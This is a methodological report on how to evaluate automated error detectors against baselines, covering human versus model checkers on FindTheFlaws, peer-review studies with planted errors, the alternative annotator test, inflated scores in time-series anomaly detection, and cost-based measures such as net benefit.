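In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on five collections of worked solutions, some correct and some flawed. For the medical collection, GPT-4 answered five-option multiple-choice exam questions and explained its choices. The researchers selected questions so that 80% of its answers were wrong according to the official key.

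Two clinicians reviewed each of the 319 questions. One was always the same medical resident, and the other came from a pool of nine, mostly general practitioners in the UK. They could search the web but didn't have the answer key, and they took a median of 29 minutes per question. The resident chose the official answer 52% of the time and the members of the pool between 51% and 59%, compared with 20% for guessing.

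Recchia and colleagues dropped the 97 questions on which neither clinician chose the official answer. For each of the remaining 222, they asked one further clinician to judge GPT-4's solution, and they gave five models the same task. They count correct solutions as the positive class, so the table converts their results to make errors positive, as in the rest of this report. It also adds two guessers.

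| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate | J | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Always-flag detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Prevalence-rate guesser | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| One clinician per question | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
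| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The clinicians could recognise errors even though their F1 is below that of a prevalence-rate guesser. Their J is clearly positive, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.47. Their F1 is low because, like GPT-4 on ReaLMistake, they flagged too few solutions, only about a third in a set where 72% were flawed.

How often people flag errors also depends on how common they expect errors to be. For the first 149 questions, the two reviewing clinicians did not know that the questions were unusually hard for GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues then told them that it got only 20% right. The resident's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' agreement rates hardly changed. A human baseline should therefore state whether people knew how common errors were, and models should get the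 same information.

Two of the models did much better than the clinicians, but this doesn't show that the models are better at checking medical advice. Most of the clinicians trained outside the United States, while the exam follows American practice, so some of their "mistakes" may reflect different standards. The questions come from a collection published in 2021, and the models may have seen the official answers in training. The selection of hard items worked against GPT-4 rather than the models in the table, but it could still affect those models if they make similar mistakes. The two reviewing clinicians agreed with each other on only 52% of the 222 questions, so one clinician's answers are a poor measure of medical opinion. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that several clinicians together might have done better.

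### Sentences and programs

The other collections in FindTheFlaws include arguments about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. Specialists marked every sentence of these arguments as sound or flawed. The primary Lojban reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language. The researchers also collected 648 Python programs, half of which had a bug, and paid two programmers to judge each one and supply test cases. The table compares people with whichever of the same five models had the highest J.

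| Material | People: recall | People: false-positive rate | People: J | Best model | Model: recall | Model: false-positive rate | Model: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lojban | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.86 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Surgery | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 | o3-mini | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.78 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Python | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 | o3-mini | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

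Human annotators clearly outperform Claude only on Lojban, where Claude flagged 30% of the sound sentences and the expert flagged about 1%. Comparing recall alone would have favoured Claude, because it flagged a slightly larger share of the flawed sentences than the expert did.

The people and the models were tested under different conditions. On surgery and Lojban, people judged only the first 20 arguments, while the models judged all of them. The surgery score is a majority vote of three clinicians, which is more work than most employers would pay for. Choosing the best of five models after seeing the results slightly favours the models.

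The sentence-level tests include only sentences on which the original reviewers agreed, which excludes between 16% and 20% of the sentences in each field. In the first 20 surgery arguments, the reviewers agreed on 168 of 204 sentences, and the majority vote of the new clinicians matched the reviewers on 91% of those. The human score therefore measures agreement on sentences that had already proved easy to agree on. It gives little indication of how clinicians would judge the 36 sentences that divided the reviewers.

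Recchia and colleagues also tested whether a checker could describe the error, using a Claude model to compare each description with an expert's. In one version, programmers had to explain what was wrong with an argument that reached the right verdict about a program by faulty reasoning. One programmer's explanation matched another's only 26% of the time, and the best model, o3-mini, reached 24%. The human baseline is low here because an argument can have several faults, and two careful readers may pick different ones. For the same reason, a detector could find a real fault every time and still get a low score.

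For two collections of science and maths problems, the "expert baseline" for describing errors comes from a model, not from human annotators. Recchia and colleagues gave the model both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the experts on 93% of the problems in one collection and 74% in the other. The best models without this help scored 75% and 65%. The baseline estimates an upper limit, since it mainly measures how much room the reference labels leave for disagreement about where the first error is.

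All the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models may have closed the gap on Lojban, so these results are better evidence about the tests and the human annotators than about current detectors.

### Marking the exact words

People agree much less when they have to mark the words that contain an error. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers and six models to do this for short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The annotators had to assign each mark to one of six categories, such as "contradictory" or "misleading".

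The crowdworkers were native English speakers with approval rates above 99% on earlier jobs. Of the 230 who took a qualification test, 50 passed, and 45 took part for about £10.70 an hour. They spent 129 seconds on each text. The models received the same guidelines but, unlike the crowdworkers, had to give a reason for every mark.

F1 can also measure the overlap between two sets of marks. It gives partial credit for marks that partly overlap, and the strict version also requires the same category. Of the models, o3-mini had the highest strict F1 against the crowdworkers' marks, at 0.33. The researchers' own marks on 12 texts agreed with one another at 0.44. Kasner and colleagues report that the strongest models mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between crowdworkers.

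They then judged whether the marks were correct. Of 108 marks by crowdworkers, 49 (45%) were fully correct and 31 were plainly incorrect. Another 17 were on a real problem but had the wrong category, and the rest were partly correct or undecidable. Of 216 marks by models, 49.5% were fully correct. The rate was 56% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

The difference between 45% and 49.5% could easily be noise, and the samples do not match. Half of the model marks came from a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles, for which Kasner and colleagues checked no human marks. Only one researcher judged each mark. The check measured only precision, since nobody counted the errors that people or models missed.

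The models' correct marks had a strict overlap of only 24% with the crowdworkers' marks, so a detector could mark only real errors and still agree poorly with the crowdworkers. Agreement with them is therefore a poor measure of accuracy. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $500 per thousand texts for crowdworkers and $3.60 for o3-mini. If the goal is to replace the crowdworkers' checking, equal quality at less than a hundredth of the price is a strong argument for the model.

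In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had more trouble with their annotators. They asked 124 native English speakers to mark errors in one-sentence hotel advertisements, given the hotel's full description. Each annotator checked ten advertisements, including two attention checks with planted errors. One of these advertised a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River. Annotators earned £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour if they passed both checks. Only 24% passed both, while o3-mini and Gemma 3 found the planted errors.

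Most of the workers' errors were false alarms. The hotel company's experts examined 60 marked passages and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a claim as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

Two people marked each advertisement, and the strict F1 between them was 0.20 for longer descriptions and 0.11 for shorter ones. Schmidtová and colleagues write that no model reached the human baseline, but their figures support this only for longer descriptions. On shorter ones, GPT-4o had a strict F1 of 0.15 against one group of workers and 0.10 against the other, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. However, GPT-4o often gave nonsensical reasons, and it marked 298 passages, while the two groups marked 144 and 161.

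GPT-4o matches the human baseline, but neither seems to do the task well. The researchers conclude that crowdworkers are unsuited to tasks with long texts and partly subjective judgements. If so, the crowdworkers' agreement is not an upper limit on a detector's performance, or a standard that a company should want a detector to match.

### Reviewers of papers and code

Researchers can directly measure how much professional checkers miss by planting errors in a text. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal *BMJ* was about to publish, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who responded mentioned two of the eight on average.

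Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise with more reviewers and more errors in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 major errors, a recall of 29%. The average rose only to 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third.

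These numbers measure how qualified reviewers perform in their usual work, which a detector might replace. They underestimate what the reviewers could have found if asked to list every error, because a reviewer who has seen two fatal flaws may not bother to report a third. The studies also measured recall without a matching false-positive rate, which is needed to calculate J.

Comparing the reviewers' 29% with GPT-5's 39.1% on the papers in FLAWS would be unfair. GPT-5 knew that each paper contained an error and could name ten passages, whereas the reviewers had to judge a whole paper and chose what to mention. A fair test would give both the same papers, instructions and number of guesses.

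Code review comes closer to such a test. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code from ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, which gave the researchers known errors to look for. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. When contractors wrote their reviews with its help, they caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. For a company that would keep its reviewers, the relevant comparison is between people with the model and people without it, which requires a score for reviewers using the model as well as for unaided reviewers. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which people who saw model-written critiques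 of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

### Whether a model can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace one of several annotators. The procedure needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same items.

The test sets aside one annotator, say Anna, and treats the others as the standard. On each item, it compares how many of the others agree with Anna and how many agree with the model. The model's rate is the share of items on which it does at least as well as Anna, and Anna's rate is the share on which she does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The question is whether

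model's rate > Anna's rate − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 if the annotators are crowdworkers and 0.2 if they are experts, whose time costs more. The test then repeats this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items, the model agrees with the others more than Anna does on 10, less on 15, and equally on 75. The model's rate is 0.85 and Anna's is 0.90, a difference of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. With an ε of 0.2, the model is three standard errors above the required level and wins. With an ε of 0.1, it is only one standard error above, which is not enough. The same verdicts can therefore justify replacing an expert (ε = 0.2) but not a crowdworker (ε = 0.1), so a paper that reports a pass should also report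 ε.

The test improves on a simple comparison of averages because it uses disagreement among people as the standard and accounts for sampling noise. But in error detection, a detector that never flags anything can pass it. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong and three annotators judge all of them correctly. The detector ties with every annotator on 95 answers and loses on 5. The difference is again −0.05, but its standard error is now only 0.022 because nearly all items are ties. With an ε of 0.1, the detector is 2.3 standard errors above the required level, and it wins against all three annotators.

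Running the test separately on the answers that annotators flagged would expose this, but getting enough of those answers would require a larger sample. Reporting J with the result would also help, because J is zero for a detector that never flags.

A pass also shows only that the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, within the allowance. That would be a considerable achievement where annotators are careful, as on ReaLMistake, but it would mean very little with the hotel advertisements.

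### Whether human labels favour people

One objection to many human baselines is that people also made the reference labels. If people tend to overlook the same errors, a second person will miss the errors the first person missed, and those omissions will be scored as correct.

Errors that the annotators miss can reverse a ranking. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, but the annotators find only the 40 easier errors and label the other 60 answers correct. A second person with the same training finds the same 40, so their measured J is 1. A perfect detector flags all 50 wrong answers, but ten of those flags count as false alarms, so its measured J is 1 − 10/60 = 0.83. The person scores higher than the detector despite missing a fifth of the errors.

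One remedy for annotator error is adjudication, in which someone else settles disputed cases. For the Python programs in FindTheFlaws, a university lecturer with a doctorate in computer science decided the 32 cases where the annotators disagreed with each other or with the original label. Adjudication corrects careless mistakes but not errors that everyone missed, because nobody disputes those. To find them, adjudicators would also have to examine the items where a detector disagrees with the labels, as Nahum and colleagues did, and a random sample of the rest.

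Planted errors make a better test, since researchers know where they are even if no reader finds them. The journal studies could measure a recall of 29% only because they had planted the errors. The comparison can still favour people if whoever planted the errors chose ones that people would notice. It can also penalise a person or model for finding an error that nobody planted. The CriticGPT evaluation also used natural bugs, but people had already caught these, so the test could not include bugs that people tend to miss.

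People may score well partly because they share the annotators' opinions, and the best way to test this is with labels that don't depend on human judgement. For the Python programs, Recchia and colleagues kept a corrupted version only if it failed the benchmark's own test cases. People scored a J of 0.97 on these programs, so their skill at finding bugs does not come merely from sharing an annotator's opinions. o3-mini almost matched them. On Lojban, the only collection where people had a clear lead, specialists labelled the sentences. A parser had confirmed which of the two answers to each question was grammatical, but not whether each sentence in the arguments was true, so some of that lead could be agreement between specialists. The two reviewers did disagree about 18 of the 48 Lojban questions, where one thought neither answer was grammatical.

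Few tasks allow such checks, and reference labels can also favour models. A model may have memorised an exam's official answers, possibly including those to the medical questions. A model that decides whether two descriptions of an error match may also be biased towards descriptions written in its own style. FindTheFlaws used a Claude model for this step, which Recchia and colleagues name as a possible source of bias. Having people grade a sample of the same descriptions, without knowing who wrote them, would show how large the bias is.

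## Which baseline supports which claim

Each claim about a detector needs a baseline that could show the claim to be false. Human reviewers are the right baseline for a detector that would replace them, but not for every claim, because a detector can do worse than a reviewer and still find errors or save money.

| Claim | Comparison that could refute it |
|---|---|
| It detects errors at all | a same-rate guesser, or a J of zero |
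| It reads the content | a detector that sees only surface cues, such as length, or only part of the input |
| It is an advance | the best earlier detector, and a current model with a plain prompt at the same cost |
| It can replace reviewers | those reviewers |
| It helps reviewers | similar reviewers working without it |
| It is worth using | reviewing everything, reviewing nothing, and a random check of the same size |

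A hypothetical detector can illustrate all six claims. It flags 60% of errors and 10% of correct items, so its J is 0.50 whatever share of items contain errors. Its other scores depend on that share.

| Prevalence | Flag rate | Precision | F1 | F1 of same-rate guesser | F1 of always-flag detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

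### Detecting errors at all

The detector's ability is the same at both prevalences, but its F1 is lower than that of flagging everything at 60% prevalence and much higher at 5%. Its F1 is higher than the same-rate guesser's at both, which is the comparison that matters for this claim.

*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests, including questions that are already on the web. The tool's F1 for finding questions already on the web was about the same as that of an "Always Flawed" baseline, but its accuracy and kappa were much higher. Its precision was 0.86, and the low F1 came mainly from low recall.

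Xu and Gao found a similar tie on Aegis, a test of identifying which agents in a conversation made mistakes. Blaming every agent gave an F1 of 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone.

Papers that report F1 should also report the flag rate, as Zhang and Beheshti do. Readers who know the prevalence can then calculate J:

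J = [F1 × (p + q) − 2pq] / [2p(1 − p)].

At a prevalence of 5%, the invented detector has (0.343 × 0.175 − 0.0125)/0.095 = 0.50.

### Reading the content

A positive J shows that the flags depend on the items, but they may depend on something as simple as length. If each claim in an answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 5 claims contains an error 23% of the time and an answer with 40 claims 87% of the time. A program that only counted words would be good at finding answers with errors.

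In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI models that interpret chest X-rays, answer length alone predicted which answers contained false or unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.78. A statistical model fitted to length reached 0.843, and adding the AI model's confidence, the type of question and other features raised this only to 0.858. A new detector with an AUROC of 0.80 on these answers would therefore be far better than guessing but worse than the statistical model that uses only length. Length did not help with short answers to narrow questions, where its AUROC was 0.449.

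Length can also predict mistakes in the reference labels. Many studies use a measure called ROUGE to label an answer as wrong if its word overlap with a reference answer is too low. If the reference is two words long and a correct 20-word answer contains both, the answer's precision is 2/20 and its recall is 2/2, which gives an overlap score of 0.18. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so the correct answer is labelled wrong, and a detector that flags long answers gets credit for flagging it.

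*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE labels with labels from a language model that judges meaning. For a detector that flags answers whose words were assigned low probability by the model that wrote them, AUROC on one set of questions fell from 0.85 with the ROUGE labels to 0.58 with the language model's labels. The paper also reports that simple rules based on answer length often matched or beat more elaborate detectors, including semantic entropy.

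Comparing only items of similar length is one way to rule out length as the explanation for a detector's score. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four equal groups by length, and its detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. Outputs in the longest group still ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so narrower groups would be a stricter test.

Another baseline is a simple detector that is given only part of the input. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that reads each turn of an agent's log separately. On the AFTraj test, it located 82 of 163 errors, as many as GPT-4.1, which could read all the turns so far. GPT-4.1 located 36 of the errors that the classifier found and 46 of the 81 that it missed, so GPT-4.1 must have used more than the classifier's cues.

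The classifier and GPT-4.1 tied because two thirds of the errors in the test were planted. The classifier located 66% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48% and 55%. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4.1 would have led by 51% to 43%. The kind of task may explain some of this difference, because all the errors in coding tasks were planted.

A model can score well from only part of the input even when the test is sound. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines how models answer multiple-choice questions when they see only the options. Sometimes they use a shortcut, such as picking the odd one out, but sometimes they infer the missing question and answer it. Similarly, a detector that sees only the sentence "A week has eight days" can flag it because it is false.

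A strong partial-input baseline shows that a detector could do well without the rest of the text, but the detector may still use the rest. To test whether a detector relies on a cue, researchers can change the cue and keep the error the same, for example by adding error-free sentences to short answers.

### Improving on earlier detectors

A new detector may beat the best published one only because it uses a newer language model. Comparing it with the same model given a plain prompt tests whether the new method adds anything. The two should also use about the same amount of compute. If the new detector calls the model ten times for each item, the plain prompt should get ten calls too, perhaps with a threshold for how many of the ten verdicts must be "error" before the item is flagged.

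The wording of a plain prompt can greatly change the baseline's score. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that a language model's recall on omissions in chains of reasoning ranged from 31% to 90% depending on the prompt. Replacing a generic prompt with one that listed the types of error raised recall by 48 points without adding false positives. A new detector that caught 70% of omissions could therefore score far above or well below the baseline, depending on which plain prompt was used. If researchers tuned the new detector's prompt on practice items, they should put the same effort into tuning the baseline's.

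Suppose 50 of 1,000 items contain errors, and the invented detector, the best earlier detector and a model given a plain prompt each flag 125 of the 1,000.

| Rival | Errors found by rival | Found by both | Only by new detector | Only by rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier detector | 22 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Plain prompt | 26 | 24 | 6 | 2 |

The new detector finds 30 errors, more than the earlier detector or the plain prompt. The test of each lead uses only the errors that one detector found and the other missed. The new detector found 10 of the 12 such errors in the comparison with the earlier detector, and 6 of the 8 in the comparison with the plain prompt. If it were no better than the earlier detector, it would do at least this well about 2% of the time. For the plain prompt, the figure is about 14%. The test therefore supports an advance over the earlier detector but leaves open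 whether the new method adds anything to the model it uses.

### Random scores that matched published methods

Research on time-series anomaly detection shows the risk of comparing new methods only with earlier ones. Time-series anomaly detectors read a stream of measurements, such as sensor readings from a water plant, and flag the moments when something is wrong. Most papers scored them using point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching a whole anomalous period if it flags any moment in it, on the grounds that one alert is enough for an operator to act.

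Point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as detected if any moment in it is flagged, greatly inflates the scores of random guessers. Suppose anomalies last 500 moments each and make up 5% of the data, and a guesser flags 1% of moments at random. TheChance that it misses an anomaly completely is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Point adjustment therefore raises its recall from 1% to 99% and its F1 from 0.02 to 0.91, while its false-positive rate stays at 1%.

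Point adjustment raises the guesser's J from 0 to 0.98. J is normally zero for any guesser, but the adjustment uses the reference labels to change the verdicts before scoring. Under a rule like this, researchers have to score a guesser with the same procedure to find the chance level.

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), Kim, Choi and colleagues compared random scores with seven published methods on five widely used data sets. They also tried a baseline that learns nothing and treats large sensor readings as suspicious. The table gives F1 scores, with the best of the seven methods in each case.

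| Data | Adjusted: best method | Adjusted: random | Plain: best method | Plain: large readings | Plain: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.216 |
| Water distribution | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.353 | 0.109 |
| Mars rover | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.239 | 0.190 |
| Soil-moisture satellite | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| Computer servers | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.080 |

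With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five data sets. Random scores did worse on the server data, where anomalies are shorter and rarer.

The plain F1 of the random scores is almost exactly the same as that of flagging every moment, because Kim and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 for every method, and for random scores that threshold flags nearly everything. On the rover data, for example, 10.5% of moments are anomalous, so flagging every moment has an F1 of 0.190. One of the seven published methods also scored 0.190 on that data.

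Even without point adjustment, most methods scored below the large-readings baseline or an untrained neural network. Kim and colleagues write that one method, GDN, beat these baselines on every data set, but their figures show it behind on the rover data. They recommend an untrained network as a standard baseline.

One proposed rule gives credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags more than K% of it. This helps, but baselines are still needed. *Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that an untrained network could still beat its trained version under this rule on two data sets.

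*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a different measure, the composite F-score, for cases where one alert is enough. This score combines the share of anomalies found with the precision of the individual flags. In the example above, the guesser's precision would stay at 5%, so its score would be about 0.10 instead of 0.91.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the replacement measures on 250 series with one anomaly each. It counted a measure as failing on a series if random scores reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. It then repeated the test using the best of up to 41 random attempts.

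| Measure | Series fooled by one attempt | Series fooled by the best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards flags near an anomaly | 11% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 8% |

AUROC did badly because each series has only one anomaly, so the positive time points are all next to each other. A random ranking still averages 0.5, but it can easily score much higher or lower. The best of many random rankings therefore scores very high, just as the best of many prompts can beat a coin flip. A random ranking's area under the precision-recall curve stays close to the prevalence, which had a median of 0.34%.

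Lyu prefers measures based on precision and recall, whereas Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC and consider the area under the precision-recall curve hard to interpret. They have different data in mind. In a medical study, each patient is usually a separate case, and AUROC is much more stable with hundreds of such cases than with one long anomaly. For error detectors, 50 faulty sentences in 50 documents are better evidence than 50 in a single document.

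Simple trained methods are useful baselines too. In *Position* (2024), Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues found that leading deep-learning anomaly detectors effectively learn linear mappings, and that their added complexity brings very little improvement. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a minimal detector trained on labelled anomalies matched or outperformed complex detectors trained without labels. Labels cost money, so this comparison is fair only for users who could get them.

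### Replacing reviewers and helping them

Human results vary so much that a claim that a detector can replace reviewers needs a test against those same reviewers, working on the same items at their usual pace.

Suppose reviewers who read all 1,000 items find 25 of the 50 errors. The hypothetical detector finds 30, so it has higher recall. But if it replaces the reviewers, nobody will catch its 95 false alarms.

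A company might instead keep the reviewers and show them only the flagged items. If the reviewers still notice half of the errors in those items, they will find 15, fewer than they found without the detector. If the flags lead them to every error, they will find 30. Researchers can't tell from the detector's recall which will happen, but they can find out by randomly assigning items to reviewers with and without the detector and comparing how many errors each group finds and how long each takes.

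### Whether a detector is worth using

Of the 1,000 items, 50 contain errors. The hypothetical detector flags 125 items, and 30 of those contain errors. Checking 125 items at random would find about 6 with errors.

Whether the detector saves money depends on how much a missed error costs. Suppose a review costs 1, a missed error costs C, running the detector is free, and reviewers find every error in the items they read.

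| Policy | Reviews | Errors missed | Total cost | Cost if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 50 | 50C | 1,000 |
| Random check | 125 | 43.75 | 125 + 43.75C | 1,000 |
| Review flagged items | 125 | 20 | 125 + 20C | 525 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged items costs less than reviewing nothing if C is above 4.2, and less than reviewing everything if C is below 43.75. A flagged item has a 24% chance of containing an error, so reviewing it is worthwhile if 0.24 × C is more than 1. An unflagged item has a 20/875 (2.3%) chance, so skipping it is worthwhile if 0.023 × C is less than 1.

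A range like this exists whenever J is positive, because errors are then more common among flagged items than among unflagged ones. But the range can be narrow. At a prevalence of 60%, it runs only from 1.1 to 2.5, and the upper limit is that low because 40% of the unflagged items contain errors. If a missed error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a review, reviewing everything costs less than using the detector, so the always-flag detector is a strong baseline at this prevalence.

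When C is one divided by the prevalence, J is also the share of a perfect detector's savings that a detector achieves. In this example, C is 20 and the simple policies all cost 1,000. A perfect detector would cost 50 and save 950. The invented detector saves 475, half as much, and its J is 0.50.

If reviewers find only half of the errors they read, a review is worth half as much, and C has to be between 8.3 and 87.5. If reviewers find every error but running the detector costs 0.01 per item, the original range narrows slightly, to between 4.5 and 43.

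Random checking is never the cheapest policy here, because it saves money only if C is above 20, and then reviewing everything saves more. It is a useful baseline when the budget is fixed. If a team can afford only 125 reviews, the detector would lead it to 30 errors, compared with 6 for random checking. The team can also use random checks to estimate how common errors are, including the kinds the detector misses, so these checks may be worth part of the budget.

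Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, it subtracts false positives from true positives after weighting them by their relative harm. For n items,

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here t is the lowest probability of disease at which treatment is worthwhile. In error detection, t is 1/C. Finding an error saves C but uses one review, so the gain is C − 1, while a false flag wastes one review. The weight on a false flag is therefore 1/(C − 1), which equals t/(1 − t). If C is 10, the invented detector has a net benefit of 0.030 − 0.095/9 = 0.019. Reviewing everything has a net benefit of −0.056, and reviewing nothing always has a net benefit of 0.

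Van Calster and colleagues apply net benefit to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They use a threshold of 10%, counting a missed malignant tumour as nine times as harmful as unnecessarily advanced surgery for a benign one. Among 894 women, the model classed 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones as high risk. Its J is 0.60 and its net benefit is 0.44.

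Treating everyone as high risk would have a net benefit of 0.43, so the model's advantage is small despite its high J. Compared with that baseline, the model spares 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery but misses 20 malignant tumours. If one missed tumour counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided, leaving a net reduction of 116.

People may disagree about how much harm each kind of mistake does. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one throughout this range. Reports on error detectors could likewise give results for a range of values of C.

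J can show that a detector works, but it is a poor way to choose the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that choosing the threshold with the highest J gives equal weight to recall and specificity and implicitly treats the prevalence as the best threshold. For a set with 5% errors, that means a threshold of 5%, which is right only if C is 20.

### Choosing a convenient baseline

There are so many possible baselines that researchers can usually find one their detector beats. Van de Bijl and colleagues note that the choice of rival models is subjective even when made carefully, which is one reason they propose a universal baseline. Opitz found the same problem with measures, which researchers often choose without a convincing argument.

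A universal baseline limits this freedom, but it cannot test most of the claims above. Beating a guesser does not show that a detector is better than a word count or a plain prompt. Researchers should state the claim first, then choose the strongest practical rival for it before anyone scores the detector. They should also set the threshold, prompts and range of penalties for errors in advance, and publish every comparison, including those the detector loses.

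Lyu put his measures, thresholds and statistical tests in a public file that records changes, and he discloses where he departed from it, such as by adding more detectors to the comparison. This lets readers see which choices he made later, though it doesn't guarantee that the choices were good.

### When only the flags matter

Some users have good reasons to prefer F1, which ignores true negatives. An editor who looks only at flagged passages may not care how many sound passages the detector correctly left unflagged. Sometimes nobody can count the correct items, for example when a detector can mark any stretch of words. Van Calster and colleagues, who oppose F1 in medicine, accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some other fields.

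Precision and recall would be more useful to these users than F1. The editor can use precision to estimate how much time false alarms will waste, and recall to estimate how many errors will reach readers. F1 combines the two with a weight that the editor did not choose.

The best threshold for F1 is half of the best reachable F1, so maximising F1 amounts to assuming that missing an error is as bad as doing 2/F1 reviews. If the invented detector's best F1 is 0.34 at a prevalence of 5%, the implied C is about 5.8. At a prevalence of 60%, with a best F1 of 0.72, the implied C falls to about 2.8, even though a missed error is just as bad for the editor as before.

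### A report on the invented detector

The following tables show how researchers could report a test of the invented detector on 1,000 items, 50 of which contain errors. The counts are also invented. The chance level for recall is again the detector's false-positive rate. The intervals for J and F1 treat the number of errors as fixed.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
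| Flag rate | 125/1,000 = 0.125 | 0.11 to 0.15 | – |
| False-positive rate | 95/950 = 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | – |
| Recall, all errors | 30/50 = 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Recall, wrong figures | 19/25 = 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Recall, contradictions | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Recall, omissions | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 30/125 = 0.24 | 0.17 to 0.32 | 0.05 |
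| J | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.42 | 0.07 |

The detector clearly finds wrong figures and contradictions, but ten omissions are too few to show whether it finds omissions better than chance. The researchers chose the baselines below before scoring the detector. One baseline flags the 125 longest items and finds 15 errors, 10 of which the detector also finds.

| Claim | Baseline fixed in advance | Baseline's result | Detector's result | Verdict |
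|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects errors at all | same-rate guesser | J = 0 | J = 0.50 | supported |
| Reads the content | flag the 125 longest items | 15 errors | 30 errors | length cannot explain the result; other cues untested |
| Is an advance | best earlier detector | 22 errors | 30 errors | supported |
| Is an advance | current model, plain prompt, same cost | 26 errors | 30 errors | uncertain |
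| Can replace reviewers | current reviewers | not tested | – | no evidence |
| Helps reviewers | reviewers without it | not tested | – | no evidence |
| Finds more errors on a fixed budget | random check of 125 items | about 6 errors, usually 2 to 11 | 30 errors | supported |
| Saves money | review everything or nothing | 1,000 or 50C | 125 + 20C | supported if C is between about 4 and 44 |
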